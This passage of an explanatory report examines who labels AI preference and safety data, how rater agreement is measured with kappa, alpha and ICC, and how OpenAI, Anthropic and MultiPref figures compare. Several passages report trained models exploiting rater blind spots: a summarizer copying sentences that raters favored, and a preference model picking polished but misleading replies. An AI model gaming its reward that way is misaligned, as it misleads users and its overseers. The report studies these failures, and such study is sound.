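# Expert and Crowdworker Labels in Preference and Safety Data: Agreement, Errors and Fidelity to Policy

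## Who labels model outputs, and how their agreement is measured

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay people to judge their models' answers. Preference data records which of several answers these people judged better, and safety data records whether they judged an answer to break a safety rule. The companies use both to train and test new models. Anyone who does this work is a rater, from people who pick up small tasks on a website to physicians, lawyers and the companies' own researchers.

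Models trained on such judgments inherit the mistakes in them, so the quality of the judgments matters. Researchers usually start by checking how often two raters give the same answer, because this requires only a second rater. It is harder to determine whether either rater is right, and agreement is evidence of that only under fairly strong assumptions.

### Preference comparisons and safety labels

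In a preference comparison, a rater judges which of two or more answers to the same prompt (the text the user typed) is better. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who has kept their deposit, and the model produces two answers. The first is short and advises the user to ask in writing for a list of deductions and, if none comes, to file in small claims court. The second is longer and warmer, but cites a statute that does not exist. A rater who looks up the statute will pick the first answer, but one in a hurry may well pick the second.

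A safety label is a judgment of whether a prompt or an answer breaks a safety policy. For example, a policy might forbid instructions for making poisonous gas. A user asks which household cleaners are unsafe to mix, and the model replies that bleach and ammonia together give off a toxic gas. Most people would call this reply a useful warning, but a rater who reads the policy very literally could call it a recipe and mark it unsafe.

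Developers usually turn comparisons into training by way of a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater prefers A is

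P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers either one, and an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices raters made. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yielded between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The training set held about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained the language model to write answers that score highly, a step that uses no human labels. If the raters favored answers with invented statutes, this step rewards the model for inventing them.

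A safety classifier is a model trained on safety labels to estimate the probability that a text breaks the policy. The developer blocks or flags any text whose estimated probability is above a threshold. If raters label a certain kind of violation as acceptable, the classifier learns to do the same.

Ouyang and colleagues collected safety labels to compare finished models. They first asked contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how someone would eventually use the output. They replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output contains sexual or violent content, whether it denigrates a protected class, and whether it would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant.

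### Who the raters are

Crowdworkers sign up through an open online platform, get little training, and are usually paid by the task. In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures for language data, James (2026) points out that completion times vary a lot, so slow, careful workers earn the least per hour under a flat rate per task.

Trained contractors stay longer, and the developer screens them and gives them feedback as they work. It hires them directly or through a data vendor (a company that recruits and manages raters). For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 such contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Candidates first flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared these labels with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said which topics and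 cultural groups they felt able to judge. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and a 6 for the written replies. Once hired, the contractors could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers rewrote instructions that proved confusing.

Domain experts, such as physicians or programmers, have professional knowledge of an answer's subject. Policy authors write the labelling policy or decide what it means. In early work they were usually researchers at the model's developer, and they often labelled data too.

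"Expert" can mean someone who knows the subject, someone who knows the policy, or someone who is well trained at labelling, and these are often different people. Suppose they are labelling an answer about how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. A toxicologist can tell whether the figures are correct, but may not know whether the developer wants its model to give them to an anonymous user. The person who wrote the policy knows what the developer wants, but may not notice a misplaced decimal point. A contractor with a thousand hours on the task might know less about toxicology than the first and less about the policy's intent than the second, yet remember the exceptions in the guidelines and apply them consistently. A statement that "experts" labelled a dataset therefore means little without knowing which kind of expertise they had.

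Each kind of labeling skill seems to help with some tasks. In James's survey, domain experts are often essential for legal text because they apply its concepts consistently and can resolve ambiguities that confuse other people. Experts still disagree among themselves, for example when they read medical images. Novices are less consistent at first but improve with feedback and worked examples. On simpler tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, pooled labels from non-experts can be highly reliable.

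### The industry's move to specialists

During 2025 and 2026, AI companies shifted their spending toward subject experts. One early sign was OpenAI winding down its work with Scale AI, which had made its name with large numbers of contractors who labelled text and images for earlier systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025), a spokesperson said that OpenAI needed more data expertise than Scale could provide, now that it was building models that reason and act with little supervision. Scale later closed a generalist team in Dallas, about a dozen people who worked on things like chatbots' writing. Scale attributed the closure to an industry shift toward more technical, expert-level work, according to Telecom Live's *ScaleAl, in which Mark Zuckerberg invested $14.3 billion, lays off entire team*, which cites Business Insider.

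Elon Musk's xAI shifted abruptly from generalist to specialist labellers. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 people, about a third of the team that labelled data for its Grok chatbot, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which cited Business Insider. The company told staff that it no longer needed most of its generalist "AI tutors", and announced in the same week that it would increase its specialist tutors tenfold in fields such as medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. In 2023 Google had begun building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees, according to Goreja (2025), who drew on WIRED's reporting about the layoff of more than 200 contractors who had rated and rewritten answers for Google's AI products.

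New vendors emerged to meet the demand. Mercor, a San Francisco company, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80% of them in the United States, and says it pays them an average of $86 an hour. In *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, Angelo (2026) explains that a contractor gives the model a small professional task, such as drafting a legal brief, and grades the result against a rubric, a list of specific criteria to check one by one. Some recruits come to this work after AI has taken over their old jobs. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, an item on reporting by The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a former freelance journalist who had moved into content marketing, found that AI had automated much of it, and clicked on a LinkedIn post from a company that promised copywriting jobs from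 $45 an hour. By October 2026, recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

The move toward specialist labelers appears uneven. Mercor's listings start at $10 an hour for what it calls bilingual experts, and one contractor in Angelo's article, who has a background in news and social-media marketing, transcribes and rates videos. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that xAI paused its hiring of specialists in June 2026, a possible change of course. xAI still had hundreds of experts on the team, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). This coverage of hiring and pay shows that companies believe specialist labels are worth more, but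 it does not measure whether those labels are more accurate.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label:

Pₒ = (items with matching labels) / (all items)

Its weakness shows up whenever one label is much more common than the other, which is the normal state of affairs in safety data. Imagine two raters, Ana and Ben, who each label the same 100 answers. Each calls 90 of them safe. Their labels line up like this:

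| | Ben: safe | Ben: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Ana: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But two people who never read the answers, and simply wrote "safe" on a random nine out of ten, would agree most of the time too. Both would write "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would match on 82% by luck alone. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes that luck out:

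κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. For Ana and Ben, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than they would by chance. The table shows why 0.44 is a fairer summary than 90%. Between them, Ana and Ben flagged 15 answers as unsafe, but they agreed on only 5 of those. That is a poor result, because the point of safety labelling is to find the unsafe answers.

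If Ben had called all 100 answers safe without reading them, he would still have agreed with Ana on 90%. Expected agreement would also be 90%, so kappa would be zero.

In preference comparisons, if the software shuffles which answer appears first, each rater picks the first answer about half the time, so chance agreement is close to 50%. Raw agreement of 73%, a typical figure for such data, then gives a kappa of 0.46, slightly higher than Ana and Ben's kappa, even though their raw agreement was 90%. Comparing raw percentages between a safety dataset and a preference dataset is therefore misleading.

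Critics of kappa point out that it depends on how common violations are in the sample as well as on how the raters behave. With the same 90% raw agreement but an even split of safe and unsafe answers, Ana and Ben's kappa would be 0.80 instead of 0.44. Statisticians call the extreme cases, where raw agreement is very high and kappa is low, the kappa paradox. One alternative, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when labels are lopsided. For Ana and Ben's 100 pairs of labels, AC1 is 0.88, twice their kappa. James describes recent work that reports both statistics, which seems sensible, preferably with the table of counts included.

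Cohen's kappa needs exactly two raters who label the same items. In large projects, dozens of people usually each label a slice of the data, and some items get three labels while others get five. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters and missing labels. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones, so that a 6 against a 7 on a quality scale lowers alpha less than a 1 against a 7. For two raters with no missing labels, alpha roughly equals kappa only when both raters use each label about equally often, though James treats the two as equivalent. Ana and Ben's labels give an alpha of 0.45.

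Researchers usually measure agreement on numerical scores, such as the overall quality ratings from 1 to 7 that OpenAI's contractors gave each answer, with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Scores vary partly because the answers differ in quality, and partly because some raters are harsher than others or score inconsistently. The ICC is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between the answers, so an ICC of 0.75 means that three quarters of the variation comes from the answers. Researchers in medicine and psychology often treat values above 0.75 as strong. Different versions of the ICC can give different results on the same data. If one rater always scores exactly one point below another, the ICC for consistency is 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is lower. The ICC can also be calculated for a single rater's score or for the average of several raters'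 scores, and it is nearly always higher for the average.

People often describe these numbers in words, most commonly using a scale from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. On this scale, which runs from "poor" to "almost perfect", 0.44 is "moderate". The thresholds are a convention, and James notes that not everyone accepts them. A margin of error is more useful. With only 100 answers, a rough 95% interval around Ana and Ben's kappa runs from about 0.12 to 0.77, which covers nearly the whole scale. Many published agreement figures come without an interval.

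### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement is easy to measure and accuracy is what people usually want. For a choice between two options there is a simple link between them. Suppose that every pair of answers has one that is really better, and that each rater picks it with probability p. Suppose also that one rater's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. Then both are right with probability p × p, and both are wrong with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Two raters who are both wrong must agree, since there is only one wrong answer to choose. Adding the two cases gives the agreement rate, here called A:

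A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With 73% agreement, 2A − 1 is 0.46, its square root is about 0.68, and p comes to about 0.84. So raters who disagree on more than a quarter of all pairs could each be right 84% of the time. Other values look like this:

| Accuracy of each rater (p) | Agreement between two raters (A) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 58% |
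| 80% | 68% |
| 84% | 73% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% |

Agreement changes little when accuracy is close to chance. Raters who improve from 50% to 60% accuracy gain two points of agreement, a difference that a small study could easily miss. Raters who are wrong 84% of the time also agree on 73% of pairs, just like raters who are right 84% of the time, so estimating accuracy from agreement requires assuming that raters do better than chance.

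Under the same assumptions, agreement between humans is not a ceiling on how well a model can do, though it is often treated as one. A judge who always picked the better answer would match any one rater's label 84% of the time, while raters match each other 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of contractors left out of training with 69.6%. By the same arithmetic, a reward model with 72.4% accuracy would pick the better answer about 83% of the time, roughly as often as one human rater.

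In the same paper, contractors who had passed the screening agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), while a separate group from the same vendors, who had not been screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. By the formula, the screened raters were 84% accurate and the unscreened raters 87%. A test of judgment is unlikely to have selected people with worse judgment, so one or more of the formula's assumptions is probably false.

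The assumption that raters make errors independently is doubtful for preference labels. A long, fluent answer that cites an invented statute will fool many raters in the same way, and these shared errors raise agreement without making any rater more accurate.

The assumption that all pairs are equally difficult is even more doubtful. Some pairs set a good answer against gibberish, while others set two nearly identical answers against each other, which is why OpenAI encouraged its contractors to mark ties. In an extreme case, everyone gets the same 46% of pairs right and guesses at random on the other 54%. Two raters will then agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, which makes 46 + 27 = 73%. Their accuracy is also 73%, not 84%. As long as raters do no worse than chance on any pair, and their errors on a given pair are independent, uneven difficulty always lowers the accuracy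 implied by a given level of agreement. Under those conditions, 73% agreement is compatible with any average accuracy from 73% up to the 84% that the formula gives.

It also assumes that the two raters are equally accurate, which matters a great deal when one is an expert and the other is not. If one is right 95% of the time and the other 76%, they will also agree on about 73% of pairs.

The assumption that there is one right answer is hardest to defend for preferences, because whether a reply should be brisk or warm, unlike whether a statute exists, is mostly a matter of taste. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, and 84% of people prefer answer A while 16% prefer answer B. Two people drawn at random will agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², which is again 73%. An agreement rate alone therefore cannot distinguish raters who make mistakes from raters who make none but have different tastes. James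 describes a growing body of work that keeps the whole spread of labels for an item instead of forcing one answer on it, and for matters of taste that looks like the better practice.

Even where there is a right label, it may depend on the instructions. When collecting training data, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final tests, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The two sets of instructions could therefore reverse which of two answers should be labeled better.

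Reliability is how far repeated or parallel labelling gives the same result, and validity is how far the labels measure what they are meant to measure. Kappa, alpha and the ICC measure reliability. If a policy told raters to mark any text containing the word "gun" as unsafe, they would agree almost perfectly but would also flag harmless history essays on the First World War. James makes the same point about oversimplified or biased guidelines, and adds that low agreement can come from real ambiguity in the material rather than poor work by the raters.

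A safety label is valid if it matches policy intent, meaning the judgment the policy's writers would make after considering the case carefully. Developers can't ask the writers about every item, so they have the writers or trusted experts label a limited set, and treat those gold labels as correct when checking everyone else's. When hiring labellers for InstructGPT, for example, OpenAI's researchers labelled the test items themselves and scored candidates against their own answers.

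## How often hired labelers agreed with the researchers who set the task

In early work on preference data, the researchers who wrote the instructions also decided what counted as a good answer. Comparing a rater's choices with theirs is therefore a rough test of validity, but the researchers often disagreed with each other, which limits the test. Between 2019 and 2022, teams at OpenAI and Anthropic published agreement figures from four projects. The teams supervised their raters in very different ways.

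### From loose to close supervision

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on people's choices among its outputs. In one task, the model continued a passage from a book, and raters picked the most "positive and happy" continuation. In another, it summarized a Reddit post, and raters picked the best summary. Raters always chose from four options, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

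OpenAI left most of the supervision to Scale AI, which supplied the raters. The researchers provided about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves and a few lines of instructions. Under these instructions, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one added information that was not in the post. Scale taught the task to a few trusted raters and collected a large set of items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items into its freelancers' work and dropped those who did badly on them. A freelancer could therefore pass by agreeing with Scale's trusted raters, whether or not those raters agreed with OpenAI. Scale checked quality against the researchers' own labels only some of the time.

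To check the quality of the data, the researchers sampled 100 questions that five raters had each answered. Two of the paper's authors also answered them. The table shows how often two people picked the same option.

| Who is compared | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
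| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

In their main text, Ziegler and colleagues give 38% and 46% as the rates of agreement between researchers and raters, but their table gives these as the rates between two raters. The table is probably right, because its margin of ±5 is about what two researchers answering 100 questions would produce, and its smaller margin of ±2 fits having five raters per question, which yields many more pairs to compare.

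Raters did worse than researchers on both tasks, but apparently for different reasons. If raters shared the researchers' standard and guessed on some questions, a researcher and a rater should agree less often than two researchers but more often than two raters, because only one of them is guessing. More exactly, the number of points by which their agreement exceeds the 25% expected by chance should be the square root of the product of the same figures for two researchers and for two raters. For sentiment, those figures are 37 and 13 points, which predicts √(37 × 13) ≈ 22 points above chance, or 47%. The measured rate was 44%, so guessing could explain it. For summaries, the prediction is √(36 × 21) ≈ 27 points above chance, or 52%, but the measured rate was only 38%. The sample was small, but a 14-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. The raters seem to have had their own standard for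 summaries.

The trained model's behavior suggests that this standard favored copying. The model copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts, and they preferred the first three sentences of a post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters were judging something other than the quality the researchers had wanted the model to learn. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but never mentioned copying, and a rater who spots a copied sentence can quickly conclude that it is accurate. Labels also went into training almost as soon as they arrived, so the researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had finished.

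The next year, several of the same researchers returned to summarizing Reddit posts, this time with larger models, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments", which made agreement with the researchers the explicit goal. They collected labels in large batches, which gave them time to check quality, and they dealt with the raters directly.

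The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to do the same and discussed their disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group of contractors from Upwork and the labelling services Scale and Lionbridge. New contractors went through paid training and, for some comparisons, immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. These contractors could ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher on a video call. Between 10% and 20% of each contractor's tasks came from a shared pool, so the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the people involved. They fired the weakest performers. They paid contractors by the hour, so rushing didn't increase anyone's pay.

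The researchers also began having contractors write down their interpretation of each summary before reading the original post. A person who has just read the post may not notice that a summary is ambiguous, because they know what it is supposed to say.

With two options per comparison, chance agreement was now 50%. Contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). These margins are one standard error, so the 95% interval for agreement among researchers is about 65% to 81%. The difference between 77% and 73% could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't suggest that the contractors understood the task better than the researchers did.

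The 77% agreement rate comes from a favorable subset of the data. It covers only pairs of summaries from a single model, because the researchers had labeled more of those than of any other kind, and it excludes comparisons where either person was indifferent. For the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that contractors agreed with researchers 73% of the time (±3) and with each other 72% of the time. Agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest contractors on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best contractors on the easiest.

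Researchers agreed with each other about 65% to 80% of the time, depending on which summaries they were comparing, and about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons. Some of their disagreement must have come from details that one person had missed or weighed differently, which discussion could resolve. Their judgments were no longer independent after discussion, though, so the 95% shows that researchers could reach a shared answer but is weak evidence that a different group would reach the same one.

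On Reddit posts, summaries that only copied sentences now did poorly with contractors, although the 2019 raters had overwhelmingly preferred them. On news articles, contractors still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked these ratings by hand. Some apparent rating errors in 2019 were therefore probably fair judgments of weak human summaries.

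### Two approaches in 2022

For InstructGPT, OpenAI kept the close contact with raters and added the screening test with its soft 75% cutoffs. Besides agreement, Ouyang and colleagues wanted a team that could recognize offensive material aimed at many groups. For legal reasons they could not select people by demographic background, so they relied partly on candidates' self-assessments. They made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized results.

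Screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (95% interval ±1.5 points), and unscreened contractors 77.3% (±1.3 points). These rates are not directly comparable with the 77% in the summarization project, which measures agreement between contractors and researchers. The two intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the unscreened group's higher rate. The gap could come from differences in the material the two groups judged or in what they paid attention to.

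Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates quite high for such a complex task, and noted that researchers in the summarization project had agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The tasks were much more varied than summarization. Contractors judged stories, advice, code explanations and anything else customers had asked for, and had to work out what the customer wanted from the prompt alone. They marked about 8% of the training prompts for the reward model as ambiguous. OpenAI told them to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which presumably removed some of the cases where people would have disagreed most.

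For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers converse with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. In one version of the task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the combined judgment of many people would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

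Most of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Anthropic invited US-based workers with the site's "master" qualification, then looked at the roughly 20 most prolific, who had produced about 80% of the data up to that point. It kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, on the theory that people who write well and ask interesting questions also judge replies better. Reading a few conversations was also easier than checking labels. Anthropic vetted workers from Upwork in a similar way. It also had a chat channel with the crowdworkers it chose, mainly to make sure the pay was fair and to hear about problems.

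When Anthropic's researchers later compared labels on about 320 examples, they agreed with crowdworkers about 63% of the time, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 68%. They called this agreement poor compared with OpenAI's results. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Even so, the 63% figure gives little support to the theory that good writers make good judges. Testing the theory properly would require agreement rates for the workers Anthropic did not choose.

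The preference model was trained only on crowdworkers' choices and agreed with crowdworkers more than with anyone else, but it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. On a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic had built to test for helpful, honest and harmless answers, it chose correctly 86% of the time, while another team had reported an average human score of 75%. The model probably did better than its labels might suggest because it learned what tens of thousands of choices had in common, and individual errors largely canceled out. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues found that removing the contractors who agreed least with researchers did not improve their reward model, and that including low-confidence labels was better than leaving them out.

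Errors that many raters share do not cancel out. The preference model was confidently wrong on three of the test comparisons, each time preferring a polished but misleading reply to one that admitted ignorance. Crowdworkers were not expected to check facts carefully, and they often chose replies with broken links.

### Comparing the figures

It is misleading to conclude from these percentages that OpenAI's raters improved from 38% to 77%, or that they beat Anthropic's crowdworkers by 14 points. The simplest reason is that the tasks offered different numbers of options. Someone who has to pick the best of four can miss the researcher's choice by picking a close second. With only two options, that mistake is possible only if the pair shown happens to be the top two, and a blind guess is right half the time.

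One can correct for guessing by using the kappa formula with chance agreement set to one divided by the number of options. The table is based on the assumption that the InstructGPT rate counts pairs of answers and excludes ties.

| Project | Who is compared | Options | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment | Researcher and rater | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
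| Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment | Two researchers | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Researcher and rater | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Two researchers | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher and contractor | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two screened contractors | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
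| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and crowdworker | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

The correction does not account for ties. Suppose two people agree on 80% of clear comparisons and choose at random on the rest. If a fifth of the comparisons are ties, they will agree on 74% overall, but on 80% if ties are excluded. Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons where someone was indifferent, and Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons where the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference. Raters in the 2019 study had to choose one of four options, however similar the options were.

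Agreement depends at least as much on how close the answers are in quality. The researchers on the summarization project, judging by the same criteria throughout, agreed 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. That 15-point spread is slightly larger than the gap between OpenAI's 77% and Anthropic's 63%. Comparisons also tend to get harder as a project goes on, because a better model produces fewer obviously bad answers.

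The most informative comparison is between the two sets of Reddit summaries. Chance-corrected agreement among researchers hardly changed, from 0.48 in 2019 to 0.46 in 2020, which suggests that the judgments were about equally difficult. Agreement between researchers and hired raters rose from 0.17 to 0.54. The 0.54 is based on a favorable estimate of 77% raw agreement. The estimate for the whole training set, 73%, gives 0.46, which is still a large gain and matches the agreement among researchers.

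OpenAI changed the pay, recruitment, instructions, number of options and models at the same time as it tightened supervision, and it kept no comparison group under the old arrangements. Closer supervision is the obvious explanation for the result, but these data can't separate its effect from those of the other changes, or show whether the feedback or the firing mattered more. Producing the training set also took thousands of hours of contractors' time and a lot of the researchers' time.

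Anthropic's corrected figure of 0.26 is close to OpenAI's 2019 results, as one would expect if light supervision leads to low agreement. But open-ended conversation may be harder to judge than a 40-word summary, so this similarity is weaker evidence than the change within OpenAI.

The researchers' disagreements with one another limit how often any rater could have agreed with them. If two researchers choose differently on more than a quarter of pairs, no contractor can match both of them on those pairs. One researcher's label is therefore an unreliable gold label for a preference comparison, and a rater who disagrees with it has not necessarily made a mistake.

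### What developers have disclosed since

Companies have published much less about the people who rated later models' answers. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The survey covered ten questions about each family's training goals and data, including how the company hired, selected and prepared its raters. Most of the detailed answers came from papers published in 2022 and 2023.

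After InstructGPT, Chalkidis found no further information from OpenAI about hiring or training raters. Anthropic says in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it works with several data work platforms, which engage and manage the workers. Google refers to its best practices in its Gemini documents but does not describe any training or screening. Meta gave more detail about Llama 2, released in 2023, for which it collected about 1.4 million comparisons. It tested candidates on their understanding of the guidelines and on how well their judgments matched its quality criteria, but these tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Meta gave no comparable detail for later Llama models.

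Companies may be protecting a commercial advantage, but Chalkidis gives more weight to other explanations: newer reports focus on reasoning and other new abilities, the basic method of collecting preferences may not have changed enough to describe again, and models now generate much of the training data. It is unclear from the documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 how much human preference data, if any, went into training.

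Chalkidis did not ask specifically about agreement rates, so the survey cannot show whether later reports include any. It does show why an agreement rate alone would be hard to interpret today. The figures from 2019 to 2022 are useful largely because the researchers also described who the raters were, what they were told and which comparisons were left out.

OpenAI has publicly released about 65,000 summary comparisons from the 2020 project, and Anthropic has released about 160,000 comparisons from crowdworkers' conversations with its models. Outside researchers can give the same pairs to new raters and see whether they choose the same answers as the original raters.

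## Expert and crowd raters judging the same pairs of answers

The agreement rates from OpenAI and Anthropic can't show how much the choice of rater matters, because the tasks differed too. A cleaner test is to have two groups of raters judge the same pairs of answers, but few public datasets allow this. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined four candidates and ruled out two. PRISM had only one participant judge each conversation, so no two people rated the same item. HelpSteer2 provided combined scores with no record of who gave them. The other two, MultiPref and MT-Bench, were usable.

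### Two crowdworkers and two experts on every pair

MultiPref contains 10,461 preference comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair on a five-point scale, from a clear preference for answer A to a clear preference for answer B, with a tie in the middle. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on reward models that uses the dataset, describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. MultiPref's creators wrote of "normal and expert crowdworker annotations", which suggests that the experts were also crowdworkers, but with more education.

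The creators assumed that raters within each group were interchangeable and left others to check this. Jha found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the pairs. The possible labels were A, B and tie, so this figure includes pairs where one expert picked a winner and the other chose a tie. It is therefore not comparable with the roughly 27% disagreement in OpenAI's two-option data.

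Jha does not report the corresponding rate for crowdworkers, but other figures in the paper allow a rough estimate. The two experts agreed on 49.9% of all pairs, and both groups were unanimous on 27.6%. The crowdworkers therefore agreed with each other on about 55% of the pairs where the experts agreed. They presumably agreed less often on pairs where the experts disagreed, so their overall disagreement rate was probably at least 45%. These figures don't suggest that the experts were much more consistent than the crowdworkers.

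*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a low weighted kappa of 0.268 across all four raters. It attributes most of the disagreement to factors such as style and vague prompts rather than to errors.

### How often the groups named different winners

With only two raters per group, a disagreement leaves the group without a majority. Someone who wants one expert label and one crowd label for every pair then has to invent a rule for splits, and the result depends heavily on the rule:

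| How a split group counts | Groups' labels differ | Groups name opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| As a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| As B if either rater chose B, otherwise as a tie | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| As A if either rater chose A, otherwise as a tie | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| As A if either rater chose A, otherwise as B | 44.9% | 29.8% |

The rule in the last row inflates disagreement between experts and crowdworkers. If one expert chooses A and the other three raters choose B, it records a disagreement between the two groups. Jha's main analysis avoids such rules by keeping only the 2,885 pairs where the two experts gave the same label as each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups' labels differed on 23.6% of these pairs, or about 680. On 9.2%, or about 265 pairs, the experts preferred one answer and the crowdworkers preferred the other. On the remaining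 14.4%, one group preferred an answer and the other called a tie.

Jha describes 9.2% as a floor, because pairs on which both groups are unanimous are probably easier than the rest. Calling it a floor is reasonable if it refers to how often the groups would clash once each had reached a clear verdict. The same 265 clashes are 2.5% of all 10,461 pairs, the figure in the table's second row.

It's tempting to read 9.2% as the amount by which experts and crowdworkers differ, but people from a single group would also clash at times. Suppose all four raters came from the same population, any two of them picked the same answer with probability A, and nobody called ties. If they worked as two pairs, both pairs would be unanimous with probability A². They would be unanimous in opposite directions with probability (1 − A)²/2. Among the unanimous items, the share with opposite winners would therefore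 be

(1 − A)² / (2A²)

With 70% agreement, the expected rate is 9.2%. The comparison is rough because Jha's total includes unanimous ties, but it shows that a rate of this size can occur even if the groups don't differ. If some pairs are harder than others, the expected rate is higher. Testing this directly would take at least four raters from the same group on each pair, and MultiPref has two.

Jha also found that the groups' labels differed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality (51.4%) as when they were close (48.1%). These figures are about twice the 23.6% in the main analysis, so they must come from the full dataset under one of the rules for splits. In OpenAI's summarization project, by contrast, people agreed more when the gap in quality was wider. The results may differ because Jha sorted pairs by the models' overall quality, and a strong model can still give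 a weak answer to a particular prompt.

### The same comparison on other data

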